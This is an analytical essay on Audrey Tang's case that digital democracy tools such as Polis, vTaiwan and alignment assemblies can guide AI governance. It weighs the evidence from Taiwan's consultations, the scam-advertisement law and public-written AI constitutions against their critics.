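# Civic Technology and Digital Democracy as a Route into AI Governance: Audrey Tang's Case and Its Critics

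## Audrey Tang's argument and where it comes from

Audrey Tang is a Taiwanese programmer who became Taiwan's first digital minister and now works largely on artificial intelligence (AI). She mainly argues that software that helps large groups find agreement can also help a society decide how AI should behave and who should control it. Others have concluded from her work and example that people who can build or run such software have a way into AI governance.

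Civic technology, or civic tech, is software, often built by volunteers, that helps citizens use, check or influence their government. Digital democracy means using online tools to let citizens take part in public decisions between elections. AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that determine how people build and use AI. Alignment means making an AI system act in line with people's intentions or values. Pluralistic alignment respects the differing values of many groups instead of one fixed set. For example, how a chatbot handles a religious question would not simply depend on the opinions of the engineers who trained it.

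### From free software to the cabinet

Tang was born in 1981, left school at 14 and went into internet start-ups. She also worked on free software, meaning programs whose source code anyone may read, copy and change. Jasmine Sun's *doing DOGE right (ft. audrey tang)* mentions projects in the programming languages Perl and Haskell. A programmer who dislikes a free software project can "fork" it, which means copying it, changing the copy, and offering the changes back to the original. Much of Tang's politics applies this way of handling disagreement to the state.

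The first large application was g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a network of volunteer programmers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours (2022), a careers organisation, Tang traced its founding to a 2012 government advertisement that showed people puzzling over an economic plan and told viewers to stop trying to understand it. Volunteers responded by building a readable version of the national budget that anyone could comment on. They then made unofficial copies of other government services, at web addresses that replaced the "o" in "gov" with a zero, and left the code open so that ministries could adopt it. Tang led the g0v version of the education ministry's dictionary.

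In 2014, in what became known as the Sunflower Movement, students and their allies occupied Taiwan's parliament for three weeks to stop a trade agreement with Beijing. Tang helped with the livestreams and the written record. Some twenty organisations held discussions in and around the building, each on a single topic such as labour conditions or the mobile network, and people used the record to start each morning from what had been settled the day before. Tang concluded that a crowd can move towards agreement if someone designs the setting well. Hers is a participant's account of a success, but the movement did have political results. The agreement never took effect, and the government she had protested against brought her in as a consultant.

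According to the Wikipedia article *Audrey Tang*, Tang became minister without portfolio on 1 October 2016, when Taiwan had no digital ministry, and was the first Minister of Digital Affairs from 27 August 2022 until 20 May 2024. Biographies tend to combine the two posts as "digital minister, 2016–2024". She has been an ambassador-at-large since 7 October 2024. Her Noema author page also lists fellowships at Columbia University, Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and the Collective Intelligence Project, a policy organisation. Tang never stood for election and belongs to no party. She told 80,000 Hours that Taiwan's premier appoints ministers from outside parliament, and she thinks this nonpartisan cabinet suits experiments in digital democracy better than a system in which ministers are members of parliament who answer to their parties. Her route into office is mostly closed in countries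 such as Britain, where ministers normally sit in parliament.

### The argument in four claims

Tang argues that democracy is a technology people can improve, that Taiwan's tools show how, and that the same methods can guide AI. The conclusion for careers is that people who can build and run these tools are useful in AI governance.

Tang has argued for years that democracy is a technology citizens can upgrade. She told Sun that it "has always been a social technology" and compared upgrading it to the way chip makers bring out new designs every year. With 80,000 Hours she used network terms, in which bandwidth is how much citizens can tell their government and latency is how long they wait for an answer. An election does poorly on both, since the voter picks a name and then waits four years. A British petition does a little better, but a signature conveys only that the matter is important.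 In Taiwan, Tang said, officials who take up a petition invite its signatories to a meeting to help work out a solution.

The main strength of this view of democracy is that it makes redesign seem ordinary. It is less convincing about who should have the authority to decide. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, objected that the people with time for online consultations are unlikely to represent the population. Tang replied that the consultations only set an agenda. Officials and interested parties must discuss what the public has raised, and others make the decision later. This answers the objection, but only by claiming less for the consultations. Better tools change what a government hears but don't settle who may decide, although anyone who sets an agenda already has some power over the result.

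Tang usually cites a 2015 consultation on Uber, which used the opinion-mapping software Polis, as evidence that the tools work. Her account of face masks in early 2020 shows the forking habit more clearly. The government rationed masks and published each pharmacy's stock as open data, refreshed every 30 seconds. Volunteers used the data to build well over a hundred competing maps and chatbots. Contributors to OpenStreetMap, the free world map, then noticed that officials were allocating masks by straight-line distance, which disadvantaged people who faced a long bus ride to a pharmacy. The ministry asked the contributors how they would do it, and Tang said that within about a day there was a better system of ordering in advance.

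Wiblin questioned whether this would work elsewhere, wondering whether the Taiwanese are simply easier to get along with. Tang thinks bad behaviour online depends more on the place than on the person, just as people who would shout at a town-hall meeting in a nightclub would talk if it were held in a library. She also points out that Taiwan imported many of its tools, including Polis from Seattle and its petition system from Reykjavik. But the same interview describes many conditions particular to Taiwan. It had an unusually strong civil society, and by Tang's account every mayoral candidate who opposed open government in 2014 lost. In the University of Oxford's *AI and Democracy* (2025), a podcast transcript, Tang cites her favourite statistic, that presidential approval rose from 9 per cent in 2014 to more than 70 per cent in 2020, with over a hundred consultation meetings in between. A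 change of president and a well-handled pandemic during the same period could also explain the rise.

Tang took longer to extend her argument from Taiwan to AI. In 2022, when Wiblin asked how far AI might threaten the liberal democratic order over the next hundred years, her answer was short and fairly relaxed, and it expressed an attitude to AI but offered no method. She worried about "authoritarian intelligence", AI that collects data without consent and gives people no way to appeal against its decisions. She hoped for "assistive intelligence", which strengthens what people can do together. She compared AI to fire, which can destroy cities but which societies manage with cooking classes and fireproof building materials.

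TIME's *Audrey Tang* (2023) reports that a year later she and the Collective Intelligence Project introduced a method, alignment assemblies, which are public deliberations meant to guide the behaviour or regulation of AI. In the Oxford conversation she described turning what people say in such meetings into written specifications for AI models. In a transcript made after she left the ministry, she makes her broadest claim, that the public can use these assemblies to overcome whatever new AI risk emerges, and says that Taiwan now holds them for every category of AI risk. Tang (2026) argued similarly from an assembly on scam advertisements: "We do not need a smarter algorithm. We need a smarter process". By September 2026 she was applying the idea to the hardest case, dangerously powerful AI. Noema's summary of her article says that slogans will not slow such AI and proposes a citizens' assembly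 representative of humanity's diversity. She has moved from fire safety to a much more urgent problem but proposes the same remedy. A national parliament can legislate against scam advertisements once the public agrees, but it is far from obvious that the same holds for a system under development in another country.

Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation in ways that serve democracy. This is a reason to doubt that Taiwan's methods can be transferred quickly. It also suggests that skilled people are needed, though there may not be paid jobs for them.

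Tang has said little about careers. She gives no advice on AI jobs in the 80,000 Hours interview. When Wiblin asked which technology project she would choose if she were 18 again, she said she would work on the same one, democracy as a social technology, which she has researched since she was 15. (At 15 she was interested in "swift trust", the speed with which strangers confide in each other online.) When he pressed her for something else, she chose the face-to-face side of the same work, such as community organising, and she didn't mention AI in either answer.

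Another exchange is more useful to someone considering a career, but less encouraging. Wiblin asked whether the government should hire its civic volunteers full-time. Tang thought many would accept two months and a few might accept two years, but for twenty years her answer was "maybe not". She described people moving back and forth between government and civil society, with each side learning from the other. In the Oxford podcast, the host, Caroline Green, suggested that governments need "plurality ambassadors", and Tang immediately agreed. Tang also promised guides for officials, academics and community groups who want to steer AI. So she believes the skills matter, but the advice to build an AI governance career on them comes from others, including 80,000 Hours in a later article.

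### *Plurality* and its critics

*數位 Plurality* (Weyl and Tang, 2024) sets out the political theory behind Tang's argument. Glen Weyl is an economist at Microsoft Research. Dozens of volunteers also contributed to the text, which is free for anyone to reuse. The Chinese word in the title, *shuwei*, means both "digital" and "plural".

The argument begins in *Plurality*'s *A Widening Gulf* with an image from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who place free societies in a narrow corridor between social collapse and authoritarian rule. Weyl and Tang think information technology is squeezing the corridor from both sides. Social media and cryptocurrencies loosen the ties between people, while machine learning and mass surveillance put control in few hands. They see an ideology behind each pressure. Technocracy expects AI to produce abundance under the direction of a small group,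 with a basic income for everybody else. Libertarianism expects cryptography and markets to replace politics, and protects individuals mainly through their freedom to leave. Weyl and Tang reject technocracy because it leaves citizens nothing to decide, and libertarianism because it leaves them no means of acting together. *Plurality*'s *What is ⿻?* argues that both mistakenly picture society as only individuals and one big whole, leaving out the overlapping groups, such as those of family, work and faith, that make people who they are.

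Their economic evidence for the harm is thinner. They observe that American productivity grew about twice as fast in the middle of the twentieth century as it has since, and they connect the slowdown and the rise in inequality with automation and deregulation. They concede that economists also cite other causes, including weaker unions and the growing difficulty of innovation. They credit the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone to a third tradition, tools that extend human abilities, so they attribute most of the period's failures but hardly any of its successes to the two ideologies.

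In their place, the book proposes collaboration across social difference. *Plurality*'s *Collaborative Technology and Democracy* uses a mathematical term for the aim, supermodularity. Roughly, this means that two separate groups working together achieve at least as much, by their own standards, as the sum of what each achieves alone. The book calls for technology that makes this gain largest where the groups differ most. Weyl (2022), in *Why I Am a Pluralist*, applies a related principle to decisions, holding that a view deserves more credence when a range of groups assents to it, even if the number of individual supporters is the same. Suppose a town of 100 people has two camps of 50. One proposal wins 48 votes in the first camp and 12 in the second, while another wins 30 in each. Both receive 60 votes, but under Weyl's principle the second is preferable because its support is spread evenly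 across the camps.

For AI, Weyl and Tang focus less on prohibitions than on moving public money and research from systems that replace people to systems that help them cooperate. Tang told Green that AGI should stand for "augmented group intelligence" instead of artificial general intelligence. She wants small, open models that can run on a phone or laptop, draw out quiet members of a meeting and summarise what they share. She said that sending chatbots to deliberate for us is like sending a robot to the gym to lift our weights. The book's position on catastrophic risk is less settled. *A Widening Gulf* lists misaligned AI among the existential dangers and criticises democracies for failing to plan for it, yet it treats strong central control over AI as a mark of technocracy. When Green asked about the lack of global rules to stop very powerful systems, Tang cited an understanding among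 nuclear powers to keep AI out of launch decisions, but admitted that it does nothing to stop proliferation.

The most substantial review is Vitalik Buterin's *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (2024). Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is a friendly critic who contributed to the book and discussed the essay with both authors. He agrees with them that designers of institutions should take account of the connections between people. His sharpest criticism concerns quadratic funding, a mechanism he invented with Weyl and Zoë Hitzig. A central fund tops up donations to public projects so that each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A lone donor who gives 10,000 dollars attracts no subsidy. Two who give 10,000 each bring the total to 40,000, on the theory that a project with several independent supporters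 is worth more to the public. But if the two donors own the project together, they gain 20,000 dollars from the fund, and they would gain more by donating more. Buterin concludes that the scheme is ideal when donors are independent, but that two who collude can drain the fund without limit. He has since proposed a version that limits how much any pair can extract.

Tang had in effect answered this in 2022. Taiwan was already using a related scheme, quadratic voting, in a government innovation contest. Each voter had 99 points, and casting *n* votes for a project took *n*² points. Nine votes took 81, and the 18 left over encouraged people to look at other entries. Registration by mobile phone made it harder to create fake voters. She wanted to leave quadratic funding, which puts real money at stake, until others had made it safer. She judged a method by whether it beat the one it replaced,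 not by whether it was optimal. That is a sensible policy for ministers, though it gives up some of the mathematical elegance that drew economists to these schemes.

A more basic difficulty is deciding which groups count. Weyl concedes that pluralism is vaguer than "majority rule" or "capitalism", and his own examples of plural institutions include Lebanon's division of offices by religion and the chamber of industries that replaced parliament under Mussolini. He answers that groups must be accountable to their members and free to change over time, and he says the central task still to be done is finding a neutral way to recognise them. Tang prefers to let software find the groups in people's own answers. Wiblin pointed out that if 99 per cent of participants agree and form one group, the remaining 1 per cent could count for just as much. Tang was unworried, partly because the 99 per cent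 might be fake accounts and partly because the exercise only sets an agenda.

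## How Taiwan's online consultations work and what they changed

Taiwan consults its citizens online through two main channels, vTaiwan and Join. g0v volunteers began vTaiwan in 2014 with a minister's backing. It combines online opinion gathering with meetings of the parties concerned. Join is the government's own petition platform. Both have used Polis, an open-source survey tool in which people vote on each other's short statements and software maps the opinion groups. Tang's case holds only if Polis finds agreement that an ordinary poll would miss and governments act on what it finds.

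### How Polis finds agreement

A Polis consultation starts with an open question from the organisers and usually a few sample statements. Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can also add their own statements, roughly as long as a tweet, but they can't reply to anyone. Tang told MIT Technology Review that trolls lose much of their motivation when nobody can reply (*The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws*, 2018).

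*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), written by people who work for the organisations behind the tool, describes how the software groups participants. It puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, entering 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Few people vote on everything, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It drops anyone who has voted fewer than seven times. With 100 statements, each remaining person is a point in a space of 100 dimensions. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds the two directions in which people differ most and uses them to draw a flat map, on which people who vote alike are close together. A clustering method called k-means then divides the map into two to five groups, using whichever number separates them best.

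The software then gives each statement a consensus score. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees with the statement as P = (1 + A) / (2 + N), where N is the number of group members who voted on the statement and A is the number who agreed. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half before anyone has voted. The consensus score is the product of all the groups' estimates.

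Suppose there is one group of 900 people and another of 100, and everybody votes on two statements. Leaving out the added 1 and 2, which barely matter at this size, the results are:

| Statement | Agree, group of 900 | Agree, group of 100 | Agree, everyone | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |

A has 820 supporters and B has only 700, but B ranks far higher because the smaller group rejected A. This gives a small group something close to a veto over the ranking.

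Whether that is fair depends on whether the groups reflect real divisions of opinion, and the software always finds at least two groups. Moats and Tseng, quoted in Li Vigni's (2026) *Online participation. A three-dimensional approach to study digital political platforms*, object to this "algorithmically-forced separation" into insiders and outsiders. In the 2015 consultation on Uber, the map's two dimensions captured 22 per cent and 6.2 per cent of the variation in the votes, so the groups were based on less than a third of it.

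Tang makes a stronger claim for Polis than the published method supports. She told 80,000 Hours that if someone mobilises 2,000 people to vote identically, their group doesn't grow, because people who vote the same count as "just one dot". In the method Small and colleagues describe, each of the 2,000 has a separate row in the data, and every row affects the map and the groups' agreement rates. Tang may have been thinking of an earlier step, in which the software bundles people into as many as 100 small clusters, but the paper describes that mainly as a way to update the picture faster.

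If such a bloc added 2,000 new accounts to the larger group in the example, all agreeing with A and disagreeing with B, and the groups otherwise stayed the same, A's score would rise only from 0.09 to about 0.10, because the smaller group still rejects it. B's score would fall from 0.49 to about 0.15. So a bloc can't easily raise the score of a statement that another group rejects, but it can greatly lower the score of a compromise.

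The organisers also have influence, because they choose the question and their moderators can remove statements. Small and colleagues say the platform relies on "benevolent moderators". Early statements also get more votes than late ones, although newer versions of Polis partly correct for this by showing new statements more often.

### From a survey to a regulation

In 2015 UberX let people without a professional licence carry paying passengers in Taiwan, and taxi drivers were protesting. The vTaiwan facilitators invited UberX and taxi drivers to a Polis consultation and bought Facebook advertisements to reach men and women across the country. Nearly 2,000 people took part, though only about 100 wrote statements. After moderation and the seven-vote rule, 1,238 people and 98 statements remained.

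The participants fell into two groups, and the one opposed to Uber was about twice as large, according to MIT Technology Review. Opponents complained of unfair competition and weak safety checks, while supporters praised Uber's service and drivers, but both groups wanted liability insurance for passengers. Agreement also depended on wording. Uber's opponents rejected the statement that taxi drivers have bad manners but accepted that taxi services could improve.

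In the data from Small and colleagues' paper, the quarrel over Uber was still by far the largest pattern in the votes, and the agreement existed alongside it. This suggests a more modest result than MIT Technology Review described when it wrote that consensus had replaced the divide. Some of the agreement was also not very informative, because hardly anyone opposes "fair" regulation. The demand for insurance was more useful because it was specific and a yes-or-no poll on Uber would have missed it.

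Tang took seven widely supported statements into face-to-face talks with Uber, the taxi drivers and experts. The participants had agreed to discuss only the Polis agenda, and the organisers livestreamed the meeting. Tang attributes the success of this approach mostly to social pressure, since a company that dismissed insurance on camera would have contradicted people in every camp. The government then adopted regulations that broadly followed the consultation.

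Tang called the outcome a "win-win-win situation" in *2024 01 24 interview with your undivided attention* (2024), a transcript on archive.tw, a public archive of her conversations. She pointed out that Uber now operates legally as a taxi fleet and that older fleets have adopted similar apps. The consultation gave the government terms to insist on, but it didn't end the dispute, which took years to settle. Uber suspended its Taiwanese service in February 2017, after parliament had sharply raised the fines for unlicensed passenger transport, and returned that April by working with licensed car-rental companies. Taxi drivers protested against that arrangement too, and in 2019 new rules pushed Uber's drivers into the taxi system.

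A consultation on online alcohol sales went more smoothly but achieved less. The finance ministry had spent about four years in fruitless talks with merchants, e-commerce companies and groups worried about children buying alcohol. In March 2016, about 450 people discussed the question on vTaiwan. Within weeks they proposed that only a few platforms should sell alcohol, and that buyers should pay by credit card and collect their purchases from convenience stores. The government put these ideas into a bill and sent it to parliament in late April. Then a new administration took office and withdrew all pending bills, and this one was never reintroduced.

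### Petitions and quadratic voting

Join has more official weight. When a petition gathers 5,000 signatures, an agency that has agreed to take part must explain point by point why it accepts or rejects the proposal. Some petitions also go to a meeting organised by participation officers, career civil servants whose job is to involve the public in their ministries' work. Officials still control which petitions get a meeting. In a January 2020 interview on archive.tw, Tang said that the officers voted each month on which two cases to take, and had handled 60 so far.

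One petition called for caning as a punishment for drunk driving, sexual assault and child abuse. More than 10,000 people voted, and they split into three camps, one of which considered caning too lenient. The statements with the broadest support were about preventing the crimes, and the proposals that followed included alcohol locks for cars. Tang values this kind of result because people found a better question than the one they started with, though a petitioner who wanted caning might disagree.

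Tang told 80,000 Hours that "exactly zero" of more than a hundred such meetings had ended in disaster, though avoiding disaster is a low standard for success. When people can't agree, she narrows the question. Before Taiwan legalised same-sex marriage, a meeting that avoided defining marriage reached rough agreement on state subsidies for artificial insemination for women outside heterosexual marriages. Small and colleagues warn that Polis works badly on narrow yes-or-no questions, so narrowing presumably means asking an open question about a specific situation.

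Polis identifies statements that several groups can accept, whereas quadratic voting lets people show how strongly they feel. Each additional vote for the same project uses more points than the last. In the Presidential Hackathon, the government's innovation contest, a voter has 99 points, enough to cast seven votes for each of two projects or one vote for each of 99. The voting helps to cut about 200 proposals to 20, which receive support to develop further, and five of those win a presidential trophy.

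Tang's evidence that the voting system works is that, by her account, voters typically support four to seven projects. If most had given a friend's project as many votes as they could and ignored the leftover points, the system would have added nothing. Her evidence shows that the rule changes how people vote. When Wiblin asked whether it picks better projects, she said only that the results "seem more balanced".

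### What became of vTaiwan

According to vTaiwan's website in August 2018, 80 per cent of its 26 cases had led to "decisive government action". That measure is vague and could include a bill that ministers drafted and then dropped. Admirers have sometimes overstated the results. One of them, Beth Noveck, directs the Governance Lab at New York University, which studies public participation in lawmaking. In *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, she describes the cases as 26 pieces of national legislation. When she and a colleague asked Tang about that figure in 2020, Tang replied that a few of the drafts had since passed parliament, which means that not all 26 were laws.

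Counting laws can also miss useful results. Tang says that people who met through vTaiwan to discuss cyberbullying decided that no new law was needed. vTaiwan did lead to an act creating a "sandbox" in which financial companies can test new products under looser rules, and Tang credits it with similar schemes for self-driving vehicles and 5G.

The best-known criticism comes from Jason Hsu, a former activist and opposition legislator who helped create vTaiwan. In 2018 he called vTaiwan "a tiger without teeth" because the government was free to ignore it. In later remarks that Noveck quotes, he said that nobody had used it for a major decision since 2018 and that legislators didn't take it seriously. Noveck agreed that its early success had not led to lasting influence, which she had "long suspected and feared". She had been more hopeful in 2018, when she told MIT Technology Review that Taiwan's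 experiment was a step in the right direction and "far more institutionalized" than others.

Hsu's charge may be slightly too strong. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang said that vTaiwan had helped prepare an amendment on electric scooters, which the legislature passed. That consultation was still under way in January 2020. But Tang offered the scooter case as "a OK story, I guess" when Noveck's colleague asked for a new success story to replace Uber and alcohol.

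In January 2024 an interviewer asked Tang about Hsu's criticism. She replied that civil servants consider Join more legitimate because each petition has at least 5,000 people behind it, while vTaiwan's participants select themselves. She added that the pandemic had interrupted vTaiwan's weekly meetings and that many of its core contributors had gone to work on contact tracing and mask maps. According to Tang, vTaiwan was now becoming more like a laboratory, with consultations on AI among its projects, while civil servants trained in its methods ran consultations inside the government. Tang reasonably described how an experiment can succeed by being copied, but she largely conceded Hsu's point about vTaiwan itself.

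A digital communications bill, itself a product of vTaiwan, would have required the cabinet to respond to citizen-led forums on issues that cross ministries, but parliament didn't pass it. Tang told Noveck that the reason was technical, since both main parties wanted a dedicated digital ministry, and she expected that ministry to make the arrangement permanent. In the meantime, she said, the process would remain effective as long as some minister was willing to call in the right officials to take part.

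Taiwan created a digital ministry in 2022 with Tang in charge, but vTaiwan did not gain permanent status. Li Vigni reports that nobody took over as its coordinator in government and that its official ties weakened. About half a dozen volunteers still meet every week, and they hold a face-to-face consultation every two or three months when enough people are available. They now work more with non-governmental organisations. vTaiwan has handled 28 cases in total, only two more than in 2018.

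Li Vigni's wider study helps show how unusual this is. It compares vTaiwan with platforms in Italy, Spain and Argentina, drawing on forty interviews held between 2019 and 2025 with developers, officials, activists and others involved in such platforms. It examines who holds power over decisions, what the software lets people do, and who controls the servers. Most of the platforms improve consultation but give citizens little share in decisions. Only Decidim, which began in Barcelona, comes close to giving citizens a joint role in decisions. Most of the interviewees build or promote these tools, so the study is better evidence of how the tools operate than of whether they changed policy. For vTaiwan's policy effects, it relies on the official figure of 80 per cent.

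### Who takes part

Self-selection also affected which issues vTaiwan handled. MIT Technology Review reported that the government used it only for digital-economy issues, partly because people who care about those are comfortable with online tools. C.L. Kao, a co-founder of g0v, thought it should have tackled pensions and labour law, which matter to many more people. Join attracts older and less technical people, and by 2020 it had received more than 10 million visitors in a country of 23 million, though some may never have signed or voted on anything.

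Tang usually replies that the consultations only set an agenda, and compares them to brainstorming, where it matters that every view is present but not how many people hold it. That is a fair defence of the online stage, and it suits Polis, whose consensus score gives larger groups no extra weight. But it doesn't help people whose views never appear. Participants can vote only on statements that someone has written, and about 100 people wrote all the statements on Uber. The agenda also had force, since by Tang's account the companies could discuss nothing else and would have suffered badly for rejecting it. Small and colleagues say that the Uber facilitators stopped recruiting once they had at least as many participants as an ordinary opinion poll, but a large sample can still be unrepresentative.

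By 2024 Tang had a better answer, a new method in which the government texted thousands of randomly chosen numbers and invited people to take part in a survey or a discussion. The people who respond are still those who have time and choose to, and someone with five phones has five chances of being invited. But the method reaches well beyond people who already follow politics online, and it also reaches children. When an interviewer asked about six-year-olds, Tang said that they would live longest with the results and should have "disproportionately more voice".

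### Taiwan's politics and other countries

vTaiwan began when the government badly needed it. On archive.tw (2025), Tang puts the president's dismal approval rating after the 2014 occupation of parliament down mainly to a loss of trust in institutions. The ministers who invited the activists in had little to lose. Party competition then kept the process alive. Tang told Noveck that opposition parties always favour open government because they gain most from it, and that members of parliament pressed the new cabinet to keep vTaiwan going during the five months in 2016 before she became a minister. In July of that year the new premier even declared that all substantial national issues should go through a similar process.

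They didn't, as the 28 cases show. The new president's party had also won a majority in parliament, so it had less need for a volunteer process to make its decisions acceptable. Karen Yu, one of its legislators, said in 2018 that vTaiwan was "not a huge priority" and had at times come "close to death". The early successes seem to have depended heavily on two conditions that didn't last, a weak government and a sympathetic minister.

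Other governments can adopt the software more easily than they can reproduce these conditions. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) reports that thousands of policy-related conversations have used it. Tang says that Community Notes, the system on X that lets users add context to posts, uses the same principle of rewarding statements that people on different sides accept. Neither point shows how often governments changed a decision. According to Noveck, Madrid's platform drew almost half a million sign-ups and 28,000 proposals from residents, but only one proposal became policy.

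Barcelona did better, although Spanish law forbids making its consultations binding. The city explains why it accepts or rejects each proposal and, when it accepts one, identifies the article or paragraph where the idea appears. It reports approving more than 70 per cent of citizens' proposals, but Li Vigni notes that this includes ideas already in the mayor's programme.

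## Using public deliberation to guide AI

Through deliberation, the public can advise a government on laws for AI companies or help write the rules on which a company trains its model. Tang calls both kinds of meeting alignment assemblies. A company must obey a law even if it dislikes it, but it remains free to change rules that it invited the public to write.

### Taiwan's assembly on scam advertisements

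In early 2024, scammers were using deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people, in ads on Taiwanese social media. Tang says Taiwan couldn't simply censor the ads because of its commitment to internet freedom, so her ministry asked the public what to do.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs sent text messages to 200,000 random mobile numbers. It received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of under 1%, according to its *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. The organisers picked a sample that matched the population by gender, age and region. On 23 March, 447 people met online for an afternoon in 44 groups of about ten. Twelve of the groups were made up of people who worked in digital jobs.

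The organisers used deliberative polling, in which people answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. On the video platform, which came from Stanford University, software timed the speakers, encouraged quiet members to talk and produced a live transcript. Tang's rule was that AI could only facilitate, and that people had to persuade the others at their table before an idea went any further. Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, records that 436 people completed both surveys. The main results were:

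| Proposal | Support after discussion | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should require users to label or watermark AI-generated content | 89.7% | −2.5 |
| Platforms should use new technology to detect AI-generated content | 89% | +2.6 |
| The government should bear primary responsibility | 86.2% | −1.0 |
| Platforms that misuse AI should pay substantial fines | 85.5% | −4.4 |
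| Platforms should bear primary responsibility | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 55.6% | −27.5 |

Nearly all of this agreement existed before the discussion, which mostly reduced it a little. Some of it was also shallow, since at least 71 per cent must have agreed both that the government should bear primary responsibility and that platforms should, although the session asked them to weigh one against the other. The last result is the most interesting. From an ordinary poll, ministers would have learned that 83 per cent of people wanted platforms to disclose their algorithms, but that support fell by a third after an afternoon of discussion.

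Tang has said that the participants had the same mix of education and occupation as the population, but the ministry's figures suggest otherwise. About 88 per cent of participants had a college or graduate degree, and 93 per cent needed a computer or the internet for work, although the organisers had aimed to match the workforce's share of about 54 per cent.

In July 2024 parliament passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act. *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Winkler Partners, explains what the act requires of Google, Meta, TikTok and the messaging company LINE. They must verify who places and pays for each advertisement, and label any that use a deepfake. Once the authorities report a suspected scam, the platforms have 24 hours to remove it and must suspend the advertiser's account. A platform that fails to do so may have to compensate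 victims jointly with the scammer. Fines can reach NT$25 million (about US$780,000), the Taipei Times (2024) reported, and in serious cases the government can restrict access to the platform.

Tang presents these events as cause and effect. In *Democratization* (Tang, 2026), she says that people met in March, the government published drafts in May and everything had passed by July. The fines, labels and suspended accounts match what the participants supported. But the four topics on the agenda concerned false information in general and didn't mention scam advertisements, and none of the published survey results deals with compensation for victims. When Tang presented the results to technology companies on 17 April, her ministry was already the authority responsible for large advertising platforms. The assembly probably strengthened the case for a bill that the government was already preparing,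 which is useful but less than Tang implies.

She also says that Taiwan had "just no deepfake ads anymore" on social media. Enforcement began slowly. Taiwan News reported that Facebook had removed more than 38,000 scam advertisements in the first quarter of 2025, but that police criticised the Ministry of Digital Affairs for not penalising Meta, which they said acted only when notified. The ministry issued its first fine that May, NT$1 million for two advertisements that didn't identify who was behind them. In August it fined Meta another NT$2.5 million for missing the 24-hour deadline, according to the Taipei Times (2025). In September 2026 the ministry reported that Meta had removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan since March 2024. Many of these may not have been deepfakes, and Meta may have caught some before anyone saw them. But TikTok removed another 45,063 in the six months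 to March 2026 after reports from the authorities, so people were evidently still seeing scams.

### Letting the public write a model's rules

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains them partly on a "constitution", a written statement of principles. In the original method, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle, rewrites it, and then learns from the rewritten version. Next, it judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and those judgements are used to train it further. A model applying the principles therefore provides much of the feedback that human raters would otherwise give, so whoever writes the principles has a good deal of influence.

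In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to use Polis to say how an AI should behave. The organisers reworded the statements that appealed across opinion groups as principles, and Anthropic trained a model on them. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The model trained on the public's principles did about as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and it showed less bias across nine social categories, including age, religion and disability.

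Tang had helped start the project in what she called her "20% project" time. On the day the results came out, she said in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Yasmin Green and Örkesh Dölet* that "the people's AI" was much better on bias. The experiment shows that ordinary people can write usable rules without making a model less capable. It is weaker evidence that the model behaves as the public wants, because a test for stereotypes covers only a small part of its behaviour. The remedy also didn't match the problem Tang described, since only Americans wrote the new rules. Her example of the bias she wanted to correct was the treatment of Muslim users, and she pointed out that most users aren't American.

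The effect on Anthropic's products was small. In 2024 it added a principle on disability rights, drawn from the experiment, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Its own staff, with comments from outside experts, wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026. OpenAI went somewhat further in August 2025. It asked about 1,000 people in several countries to judge answers from its models and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It changed some passages where the two disagreed but declined to make other changes. No outside body could require either company to accept the participants' views.

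Meta has held public forums on AI with Stanford in the United States, Brazil, Germany and Spain. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* says the findings will inform research and policy recommendations, but this does not commit Meta to anything. vTaiwan ran a consultation on AI with Chatham House, a British think tank, using a $100,000 grant from OpenAI. The participants agreed that AI should be more sensitive to local cultures and that a variety of open-source models should survive. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *How Public Participation Can Improve AI Governance* reports that they saw a rare chance to influence developers but doubted that anyone would take them seriously.

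A meeting in April 2024 shows why they might doubt it. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, Tang asked Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to respond to the Taiwanese assembly's main requests. Google described a labelling tool that YouTube had launched the month before. Meta's representative praised citizen deliberation, described the industry's work on watermarks and added that AI-generated content isn't necessarily harmful. These replies politely described what the companies were already doing. Taiwan made deepfake labels compulsory in advertisements only when parliament passed a law.

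Tang's proposed solution to this is for communities to train models themselves. Workshops in Taipei and Tainan in 2023 produced a constitutional document for TAIDE, Taiwan's own language model. She told Green that when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, any community can hold a meeting and adjust the model without waiting for the company. In *Democratization* she warns that a country can own its servers and still run a model with the values of Silicon Valley or Beijing. Community training gives people real control over released models, but no say over the systems that the leading companies keep private, which are the ones that worry safety researchers most.

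### The 6-Pack of Care

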